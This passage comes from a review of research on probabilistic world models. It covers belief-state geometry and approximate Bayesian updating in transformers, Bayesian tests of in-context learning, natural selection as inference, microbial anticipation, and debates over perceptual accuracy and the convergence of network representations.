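In this process, though, each belief goes with its own prediction for the next symbol, so the fractal might only reflect the network's outputs. A second experiment therefore used a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 different states of belief about this process. Many of these give the same probabilities for the next bit and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed differences in next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network presumably keeps these distinctions because they will affect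 its later predictions.

This is the clearest evidence that a network's inner state can encode a posterior. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network uses that posterior for Bayesian updating. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states. For a board game or natural language, a full list of probabilities would be far too long for the network to hold, so it would have to compress its beliefs.

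### An approximate update

A transformer cannot easily apply Bayes' rule one step at a time, because each new belief depends on the one before, while each layer processes all positions in a sequence at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of process to work out what small transformers do instead.

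In a transformer, attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. The researchers found that it starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence, with smaller corrections for older symbols. The cat example uses numbers from one of the researchers' processes, in which each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step. For a creak and then a thud, this method gives 35%, 53% and 13%, while Bayes' rule gives 32%, 51% and 17%. The next part of the network then adjusts this rough answer to nearly match the correct posterior.

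The theory also predicted when such a network would fail. Suppose the cat moves so often that it stays put less than a third of the time. A creak tonight then makes the cat *less* likely to be in the creaky room tomorrow night, more likely the night after, and so on. One attention unit can add a correction only in positive amounts, so it cannot reproduce this alternation. Networks with one unit did learn an incomplete representation and predicted worse. Those with two units found the solution the theory predicted, with one unit supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

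These networks therefore end up close to the posterior without applying Bayes' rule step by step. This study gives the most direct evidence about updating of any described here, and it suggests that the networks approximate Bayesian updating in a way that suits their architecture. However, it covers only small networks and one family of processes, and the researchers could not fully describe the final bending step.

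### Separate beliefs about separate things

A belief about several things together can take a lot of space to store. If a mouse is tracking five cats, each in one of three rooms, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and a complete belief takes 242 independent numbers. If the cats move independently and each noise the mouse hears shows what every cat is doing, the mouse can keep a separate belief about each cat, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, without losing any information.

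In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment. They combined the outputs of five independent processes into a single stream of 432 symbols, with nothing to indicate that each symbol had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas a complete joint belief would have needed 135 to reach the same share. Networks four times as wide had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint belief but gave similar results. Each process had its own nearly separate set of directions in the activity, so these beliefs do well on separate change, one of the tests for concepts given earlier.

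The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which made separate beliefs about the five processes inaccurate. A genuine symbol is evidence about all five processes and a random one is evidence about none, so a symbol that is unlikely under one process is also weaker evidence about the other four. Only a joint belief can take this into account. At every noise level, the networks first settled on about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions and their predictions improved.

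Early in training, the networks held an approximate posterior that was compact, divided into parts and less accurate than it could have been. The researchers used no weight decay, so the preference for a compact, divided form must come from something else in the architecture or training. Older recurrent designs partly shared this preference. But the data came from five processes, and it is less clear how a network would divide up a world whose parts are harder to separate.

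### Are language models Bayesian?

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The derivation suggests that they should do this in a roughly Bayesian way, since they train on logarithmic loss over an immense variety of text. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this with a condition that any Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

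The condition is that a predictor cannot learn anything from its own guesses. For the earlier coin of unknown bias, the probability of another head after seven heads in ten flips is 8/12, or two thirds. If the predictor generates the eleventh flip itself using that probability, it gets a head two thirds of the time and its next prediction rises to 9/13. It gets a tail one third of the time and the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is still exactly two thirds. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the average drifts, the predictor is changing its beliefs in response to data it generated itself.

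Falck and colleagues showed six language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, a series of coin flips and had them continue it. After seeing 50 flips and generating 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common after 100 generated flips. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve. In one test, the prompt gave the variance of the data as 1, but GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian predictor's variance would be at least 1, because uncertainty about the curve's centre can only add to the spread. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

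They acknowledged that long continuations are a severe test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so at some point in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. By contrast, the later paper *Position* (2025) found that networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction became slightly too confident over the first few invented steps and then stabilised. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models answering questions also drifted early on and then largely settled. A stable average is necessary for Bayesian prediction but does not prove it, and a model that settles only after drifting has still changed its predictions without evidence.

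### What order effects cost

Shuffling the examples in a prompt should not change a language model's prediction if their order carries no information, but it often does. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this dependence on position a clear violation of the assumption behind Bayesian accounts.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that sensitivity to the order of examples rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that it is more useful to ask how much this sensitivity increases a model's loss. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 67%, and a model predicts 60% when the examples are in one order and 74% when they are in another. The average of the two predictions is exactly right. Using just one of them adds about 0.016 bits of loss per flip to the ideal predictor's 0.91. They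 prove that the expected loss from a single order always equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for not averaging. A model whose predictions are good on average therefore cannot be very sensitive to order.

They then compared two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with exact posteriors. After 256 flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. These scores were calculated with 1% uniform guessing mixed in to prevent infinite losses. On a harder task, continuing a list of paired numbers, the smaller model's extra loss was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

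On their own, the figures for 256 examples provide little evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule. With 150 heads in 256 flips, the observed frequency and a typical Bayesian estimate are both 58.6%, so a model that only counted would do equally well. The two methods differ when there are few examples. After a single symbol, a rule that copies observed frequencies gives every other symbol zero probability, whereas the language model gave some probability to symbols it had not yet seen. Chlon and colleagues found that the model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian estimates than to the observed frequencies, and that this difference was largest when there were few examples.

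The findings of Chlon and colleagues and Falck and colleagues conflict less than the titles suggest. Chlon and colleagues scored one prediction at a time on real data, while Falck and colleagues fed models their own output, so small errors could build up. Over short stretches of coin flips, Falck and colleagues also found most models close to the Bayesian range. Together the studies support the claim that a language model's outputs roughly match a posterior in simple tasks, but they also show that its beliefs need not remain consistent over a long chain of its own predictions. Both studies used models that have since been superseded.

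### Calibration after further training

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Logarithmic loss rewards calibration, but developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and this training may not reward calibration. Suppose a grader in the game with two coins rewards the network only for naming the more likely side. After two heads, the network should always say "heads", and it would get the same reward whether its stated probability were 72% or 99%.

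GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst in Falck and colleagues' tests, and they were the only two models tested that had received instruction training. The most informative comparison is between GPT-3.5 and the largest GPT-3, which are broadly similar apart from that training. GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian standard. Falck and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings, including OpenAI's own, that instruction training generally makes a model's probabilities less reliable. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that the training caused the difference.

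Further training can also have the opposite effect. When the same researchers trained a small version of GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of flips from coins with random biases, its predictions came closer to satisfying the martingale condition, though it still failed some of the tests.

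## Models and probabilistic behaviour in evolved organisms

Natural selection, like training, can arrive at a posterior through feedback alone. It shifts a population towards the variants that do better, and in its simplest form it follows the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule.

### A population as a posterior

Suppose half the mice on an island have thick coats and half have thin ones, and every offspring inherits its parent's coat. In a cold winter, thick-coated mice leave three offspring each on average and thin-coated mice leave one. These averages are the types' fitnesses, and the mean fitness of the population is 2. According to what biologists call the replicator equation,

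new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness,

so the shares become 0.75 for thick coats and 0.25 for thin ones. After a second cold winter they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Someone who gave two hypotheses equal probability, and then saw evidence three times as probable under one as under the other, would also end up with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed this match independently. The old shares correspond to the prior, fitness to the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the new shares to the posterior.

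Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes that natural selection literally is Bayesian inference. The equation they share does not support this alone, because it describes anything that grows in proportion to its size. For example, if two savings accounts pay different interest rates, the account with the higher rate will hold a growing share of the total money. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) argues that the analogy does little more than match the labels in one theory to those in the other.

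The match also breaks down in most real populations. In Bayes' rule, how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence does not depend on its prior probability, but a type's fitness often depends on how common each type is. If cats look for the more common coat colour, the rarer colour has an advantage until it becomes common, and the population may stay mixed indefinitely. Harper therefore treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation. Chance also matters in small populations. With two mice of each type and four mice in the next generation, there is a 26% probability that the thick-coated type fails to increase, even though it is three times as fit.

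Mutation changes the equation. If one offspring in ten has the other type's coat, the shares after the first winter are 0.70 and 0.30. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) showed that selection followed by mutation matches prediction in a hidden Markov model, like the model of the mouse that allowed for the cat having changed rooms. The influence of old evidence on such a population tends to fade exponentially fast, so Akyıldız compares evolution to tracking rather than learning. The tracking is accurate only if the mutation rate suits how fast the environment changes.

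*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) treats each mutation as a natural experiment. The mutant offspring receives the treatment, and its parent, which lives in the same place and otherwise has the same genes, is the control. Mutations arise roughly at random with respect to whether they help, so the difference in fitness between offspring and parent measures the mutation's causal effect. For asexual organisms in an unchanging environment, Iacovacci proves that the change in mean fitness is the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, plus a term for the effects of mutations. On the island, selection alone would raise mean fitness from 2 to 2.5, but mutations lower it by 0.1, to 2.4.

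A lineage can therefore gain causal information that a passive observer would lack, but this information is about how a mutation affects fitness. Selection can make thick coats common without any mouse having information about winters. The "posterior" belongs to the population, and an observer interprets the population shares as probabilities, as with the counters at the football ground. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) also distinguishes models in which the replicator equation performs the update from models in which the individual players do.

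### What information is worth to a lineage

Selection favours individuals that predict only if the benefits of prediction increase growth by more than the resources it uses reduce it. Suppose winters are mild or cold with equal probability. A mouse whose coat suits the winter leaves four offspring, and a mouse with the wrong coat leaves none. A lineage that produces half of each coat doubles every year, while one that always predicted the winter and produced only the matching coat would quadruple. Perfect prediction therefore raises the base-2 logarithm of yearly growth by one bit, which equals the entropy of the winter.

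Now suppose that the autumn berries indicate the right winter 80% of the time. Like the smell in the two-armed maze, they carry 0.28 bits of information. The best response is to give 80% of offspring the coat that the berries indicate. The lineage then grows by a factor of 3.2 in four years out of five and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 in the fifth, so its average growth is 1.28 bits per year. This is 0.28 bits more than without the berries, which makes the average yearly growth factor about 21% larger.

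Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 2010 that a cue can raise long-run growth by at most its mutual information with the environment. *The fitness value of information*, an earlier paper, proves the limit for a perfect cue. Suppose one lineage has a perfect cue to the coming winter. A second has no cue, but each year it produces the different coats in the same proportions as the first does over many years. If a kind of winter has probability p, at least a share p of the second lineage's offspring will have the right coat for it, so the second lineage falls behind by a factor of at most 1/p that year. The average logarithm of 1/p is the entropy of the winters, so a perfect cue cannot raise long-run growth by more than that, however large the advantage of having the right coat.

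Information often increases growth by much less than the limit. If a mouse with the wrong coat still leaves three offspring, the berries add only about 0.11 bits, or 8% more growth. A sense organ that reduced the number of offspring by a tenth would still give a net benefit in the harsh version of the example but not in this mild one, although it would supply the same information in both. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) also finds that each further bit adds less to growth than the one before. If the resources a sense requires rise steadily as it improves, selection should stop improving it before it is as good as possible.

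The limit assumes that the whole lineage receives the same cue. If each mouse instead made its own independent observation and was right 80% of the time, the errors would average out and about 80% of the coats would be right every year. Growth would be 1.68 bits, a gain of 0.68, even though each mouse had only 0.28 bits of information. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) develops measures that generalise mutual information to cases where the simple assumptions fail.

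### Microbes that prepare for what comes next

The bacterium *E. coli* lives in water and soil as well as in the guts of mammals. *The cognitive cell* describes how a cell that enters an animal's mouth warms up immediately but runs short of oxygen only later, in the gut. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported that warmth alone shifts the bacterium's gene activity towards the pattern it uses when oxygen is scarce. They then bred bacteria in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen, and the link weakened in fewer than 100 generations.

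In 2009, Amir Mitchell and colleagues found a similar case in *E. coli*. In the gut, the bacteria usually encounter the sugar lactose before another sugar, maltose. Lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on those for lactose. Bacteria that repeatedly encountered lactose without maltose in the laboratory lost the response over many generations. The one-way link and its loss both suggest that the response is an adaptation to the usual order of the sugars, not a side effect of how the genes are connected.

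Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, give the example of a microbe that increases its capacity to take up iron while iron is plentiful. This makes sense if iron usually becomes scarce afterwards. The evidence is still limited. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* identifies only two earlier studies that reported anticipation in *E. coli*, and extends the search to seven carbon sources.

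These microbes barely have a model. Instead, they use the heuristic "if it gets warm, prepare for low oxygen." This rule is no more causal than the mouse's trust in the lamp, since a sun-warmed pond would trigger it too. The lineage, not the individual cell, learned the regularity and had to unlearn it when the regularity changed.

According to *Biological Prescience*, anticipation helps most when patterns are reliable and responses are slow, while organisms in erratic environments sometimes switch between responses at random, like the lineage in which half the members had each coat. Katz and Springer (2016), in *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments*, modelled a harder case, in which the way the environment fluctuates also changes. They show that microbes could in principle grow according to a particle filter, a method of approximate Bayesian inference that keeps many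 guesses at once, copies those that predict well and drops the rest. This strategy has not been observed in microbes.

A population can also anticipate events when its individual members do not. In *Trusting the hand that feeds*, simulated microbes evolved under a regular feeding schedule, with no cue to signal each delivery. In some runs, the population as a whole rose and fell in time with the schedule, though no individual microbe regulated itself to match the schedule.

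### Simulated agents with memories that can be measured

In simulations, researchers can record everything inside an evolved agent and measure how much of it is about the outside world. Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami did this in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012). Their agents moved left and right beneath falling blocks and had to catch small ones and avoid large ones. The agents' sensors had a gap in the middle, so a single reading was often not enough to judge a block's size or direction.

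The researchers defined representation as the information an agent's internal state shares with the environment beyond what its sensors currently supply. The cart that steers towards a lamp scores zero because its state adds nothing to the current sensor readings. A cart that remembers whether a lamp flashed on the left or the right scores one bit after the lamp goes out.

This measure rose as selection improved the agents' performance, both in ordinary artificial neural networks and in networks of small probabilistic logic gates. Nobody rewarded the agents for representing anything, so this is direct evidence that selection for success can produce stored information about the environment. But the agents could not solve the task from current sensations alone, and Brooks's objection to models is weakest for such tasks. The measure also counts stored information about the environment that the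 agent does not use or that is not causal.

### Combining sight and touch

The best-known evidence for Bayesian behaviour in people comes from tasks that combine two senses. Suppose you judge the height of a small ridge by looking at it and feeling it. Your visual estimates have a variance of 1 and your estimates by touch have a variance of 4. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and you have no other expectations about the height, the posterior mean weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

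weight of sight = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8, weight of touch = 0.2.

If sight gives an estimate of 50 millimetres and touch gives 55, the best combined estimate is 51. Its variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance from either sense alone.

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this rule with a virtual ridge that people could see and feel. The researchers first measured how reliable each sense was by itself, then made the two disagree slightly. When the images were clear, people relied mostly on sight. As the researchers added visual noise, people's judgements shifted towards touch by about as much as the rule predicted. Judgements based on both senses were also about as reliable as the rule predicted.

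A fixed habit of trusting sight would not have produced the shift, so people have some information about how reliable each sense is at the time. The experiment does not show how the brain stores that information, and Orhan and Ma found that simple networks also learn to weight signals correctly from feedback that contains no probabilities.

### When people fall short of Bayes' rule

In other tasks, people's perceptual decisions fall short of the ideal in many ways, which Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed in 2018. People misjudge how common different outcomes are, give some cues too much weight, and report more or less confidence than their accuracy justifies. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build models that describe what observers do, including their mistakes.

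Imperfection alone is only weak evidence against approximate Bayesian inference, since selection stops favouring greater accuracy once achieving it reduces fitness more than it helps. But this reply makes a second criticism more pressing, that a Bayesian account can be fitted to almost any behaviour. Suppose a mouse smells food on the left and goes right. If it began with equal priors, the smell should have raised the probability of "left" to 80%. A theorist can still call the choice rational by supposing that, before the smell, the mouse gave "right" a probability of 90%, so that the smell raised "left" to only 31%. If that fails, the theorist can change the assumed reliability of the smell or the assumed harm from an error.

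The criticism applies whenever researchers choose these quantities after seeing the behaviour. It applies much less to Ernst and Banks, who measured the reliability of each sense separately and then predicted the combined judgements. Their evidence is strong, but it concerns one simple calculation and does not establish that people handle more complicated beliefs in the same way.

### Does selection favour accurate perception?

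The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolved perceptions do not resemble the world at all. *Objects of consciousness* sets out his interface theory, in which perceptions are like icons on a computer's desktop. An icon helps the user manage a file, but its colour and position reveal nothing about the circuits that store the file.

One argument for this view is a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) that compares two ways of choosing between sensations. The "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable state has the higher payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could lie behind each sensation, then picks the sensation with the higher average. The paper's example has three foods, worth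 20, 4 and 3 points, and two sensations, which we can think of as smells.

| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First smell | 8% | 69% | 23% | 5.0 |
| Second smell | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.6 |

An organism using "Truth" takes the first smell to mean the 4-point food and the second to mean the 3-point food, so it picks the first and gets 5 points on average. An organism using "Fitness-only" picks the second and gets 6.6. If payoffs and priors vary arbitrarily, the theorem shows that "Fitness-only" has a strict advantage with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible sensations. For 100 sensations, that is about 98%.

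The names of the strategies are misleading. "Fitness-only" wins, but it uses more information about the world than "Truth" does, because it needs the whole posterior over states of the world while "Truth" keeps only one guess. The result fits Wentworth's argument that a good decision-maker stores a posterior, and it is not evidence against world models. Prakash and colleagues reply that they described both strategies in terms of the world only to compare them fairly, and that real perceptual inference takes place among representations that need not resemble the world.

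Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) offer a better argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, about which distinctions the senses should preserve. People can live only where oxygen makes up about 19.5% to 23.5% of the air. An animal with just two percepts would do better to perceive "safe" and "unsafe" than "less oxygen" and "more oxygen". The first pair tracks the payoff but doesn't preserve the order of oxygen levels, because "unsafe" covers both low and high levels.

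Prakash and colleagues then count how many payoff functions respect that order. With five amounts of a resource and three levels of payoff, about one function in seven does. With ten amounts, it is about one in 500, and the proportion approaches zero as the number of amounts grows. The count gives jagged functions the same weight as smooth ones, which they defend as the only unbiased choice. But payoffs in nature are rarely jagged, since a pool slightly saltier than a good one is usually also good.

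### What changing goals do to perception

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that these arguments consider one goal at a time. They imagine a frog that needs moderately salty pools for its eggs but finds the best food in the freshest ones. Suppose that in very fresh, fresh, salty and very salty pools, laying eggs is worth 0, 6, 4 and 0 points, and feeding is worth 10, 6, 0 and 0. The frog has two percepts, each covering two kinds of pool, and it can always choose between the two percepts.

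| What the frog perceives | Eggs | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling or extreme | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Fresher or saltier | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

If only eggs mattered, the first way of perceiving would easily do better, but when both goals matter equally, the percepts that preserve the order of salinity do better.

Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evolution. Each agent saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green, and this colour assignment could mutate. They counted perception as accurate if a single cutoff separated the amounts that looked red from those that looked green. For each number of goals (payoff functions), they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations, with 1,000 agents per generation making 100 choices each. With one payoff function, accurate perception came to dominate in 8% of runs, mostly by accident, because the best amounts happened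 to lie near one end. It came to dominate in 12% of runs with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

The variety of goals mattered more than their number. With only two goals, accurate perception won every time if the goals' payoff functions hardly overlapped, and 91% of the time if they overlapped by about half. The test of accuracy is weak, though, because splitting 11 amounts at a single point preserves little more than "less" and "more". The agents also knew the current payoff function and used it to calculate which colour was better, so the simulation shows which percepts are useful to an agent with that knowledge, but not how the knowledge evolves.

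The two sides agree that selection rewards only fitness, but disagree over whether the same percepts must serve every goal. Hoffman's side defines a separate payoff function for each combination of organism, state and kind of action, so a hungry frog and a breeding frog could have different percepts of the same pool. Berke and colleagues require one fixed mapping from the world to percepts, though the frog can respond to those percepts differently as its goals change. As evidence, they cite visual illusions in which two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal, but they acknowledge that psychologists dispute how far goals can alter perception.

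Prakash, Stephens and colleagues argue that their theorem still holds when goals change, because the same payoff function applies to both strategies at any given moment. That is true, but the theorem compares two ways of using fixed senses and does not cover which senses would evolve. Even if perception could change with every goal, the sense organs would still have to supply every distinction that any of the goals required.

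In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a result that covers both positions. A fixed perceptual system loses something by merging two states of the world exactly when the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over all the organism's tasks, is above zero. With one task, the best percepts can be like Hoffman's icons. New tasks can add to the distinctions that matter but never remove any. An organism with too few percepts to make all these distinctions should merge the states that are rarest or differ least in payoff.

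A single goal can also favour accuracy when the organism can change its situation, as Barton Anderson argued against Hoffman in 2015. An animal that perceives only "unsafe" cannot tell whether it needs more oxygen or less, so it does not know which way to move. Angelucci similarly argues in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that apparently useless information can raise fitness in a changing environment, even for an organism that uses no more bits than its rival.

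In these results, selection favours accuracy only about differences that affect what an organism should do. Berke and colleagues allow that a dung beetle, with few goals, might perceive its ball of dung much as Hoffman describes. People have many more goals, so selection is more likely to preserve more of the world's structure in human perception. But a frog could rank every pool correctly by salinity without any information about what makes the water salty.

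## Whether different learners arrive at the same model

Two frogs that rank every pool correctly by salinity will lay their eggs in the same places, but one might taste the water while the other judges by the plants growing there. Learners that "arrive at the same model" could share any of five things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| What two learners share | What this means | A case in which they do not share the next |
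|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | They act alike in the situations considered | Two gamblers back heads at even odds. One remembers only which side came up more often, the other the exact count |
| Information | Each learner's internal state determines the other's | Both store the count, but one uses a scrambled code in which 3 and 4 look nothing alike |
| Representation | The states match after a simple recoding, such as a rotation, that preserves which things are similar | Two networks arrange the hours on a circle, then add them in different ways |
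| Algorithm | They go through the same steps | Two programs search a maze in order of distance from the start, but keep their lists of places in different forms |
| Parts | Matching components do matching jobs | There is no stronger degree in this list |

Two networks can represent the same information differently, which affects most of the measurements below. Suppose a network stores two numbers for each place, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), so B is nearest to A. A second network stores the first number multiplied by ten, then divides it by ten when computing its output. It behaves identically and has lost no information, but C is now nearest to A.

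Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this kind of stretching can depend on chance. In a simple linear network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, the random starting weights affect the final distances, so two runs generally end with different distances, however much data they receive. Weight decay, which favours small weights, removes this difference between runs on the same data. However, several of the theorem's predictions failed in tests on networks that did not meet its assumptions.

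### What shared tasks guarantee

Nayebi proves that two agents must have information in common if they do well enough at the same bets and remember nothing superfluous. Suppose mice bet on whether food is on the left, and a bet counts as clear if the chance is at least 75% or at most 25%. One smell makes the chance 80%, another 90% and a third 20%, so all three bets are clear. A mouse that bets almost as well as possible must distinguish the third smell from the first two, because it calls for the opposite bet. If it also has minimal memory, it does not distinguish the first two. Mice that meet both conditions therefore have two memory states, and we can translate one mouse's states into another's by relabelling them.

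In general, we can label each history with the right choice for every bet: for, against, or too close to call. The agents' memories match one to one under three conditions:

1. Both agents' average regret approaches zero on the same family of bets.
2. Each agent's memory is the same for any two histories with the same labels.
3. Whenever two histories have different labels, some bet in the family has a clear answer after each history, and the answers are opposite.

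The third condition is stricter than it looks. In this example, adding a fourth smell that made the chance 50% would violate it, because that smell's label would differ from the others without clearly favoring the opposite bet.

The corollary does not apply to agents with different tasks, such as the two that coloured squares on a board for different scores. Minimal memory is also a strong assumption for a large network, which can store distinctions its task does not require. Even when all the conditions hold, the relabelling can be arbitrary, so things that one agent represents as similar may not be similar in another's representation. The mice in the example also share less than a posterior.

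### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers have also compared trained networks directly. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things.

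The researchers compared vision networks with language networks using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language network, then calculated the share of neighbours that matched. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average, and networks with identical representations would score 1.

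Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks might converge. The more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations will work. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the range they are likely to reach.

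They support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world. A learner trains to tell observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. The best such learner gives two observations a and b a similarity of

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. If red and orange things occur together four times as often as chance would predict, this is 2 bits. Suppose also that every event produces one picture and one sentence, and no other event produces the same ones. Then the probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences end up with the same similarities.

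Real captions do not meet this condition, because they leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the information shared by pictures and captions to limit how similar networks' representations can become. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the same assumption. It also argues that a statistical model of reality, in Huh and colleagues' sense, is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. The similarities in the proof are a clearer candidate for what representations converge on, but only for the learners the proof covers.

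### What later measurements found

In a small collection, two networks may agree on an item's nearest neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, and the score for agreement between vision and language networks on ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision network might be a car in the same pose, while in a language network it might be a caption about the same model of car. Agreement remained strong among vision networks and among language networks.

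The score stayed stable when the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of the collection. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More informative captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ranking of similarities, agreement between vision and language networks reached only 51% to 58% of the level found between vision networks.

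Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continued the original trend. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction and common-sense completion, but not when they measured it by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures give unrelated networks higher scores when the networks represent each input with more numbers. Researchers also usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled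 ones.

After this correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The neighbour score's correlation with language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near one another, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so this "local" agreement is still coarse.

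In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contrast is between local and global structure. They connected all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links two networks shared. This global measure, which ignores distances, also rose with ability. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. When a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 39%, the global score fell to 35% of its original value and the neighbour score to 39%. Penalising length differences more heavily flattened the trend with ability.

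Shi and colleagues find weaknesses in each of these arguments. About 88% of the links that vision and language networks share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure used by You and colleagues mostly repeats the local one. The collapse in large collections is at least partly due to a finer scale, since the ten nearest items out of millions are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. The correction for chance can reverse a trend, as it did in one family of language models, where the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

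They also show how two networks could give every item the same neighbours but have different distances between items. In an idealised model, two training objectives put the distances in the same order but space them differently. With one setting, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 in one network become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. Every item keeps the same neighbours, but CKA stays below 1.

Differences between captions add noise to all these comparisons. Five people who describe the same picture will mention different details, and some language models are more sensitive to this than others. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to separate what the captions share from what is peculiar to each. With single captions, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters matched a vision network better than any of the 7-billion-parameter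 language models did. After correction for caption differences, the encoder fell behind the Pythia family of language models on video clips.

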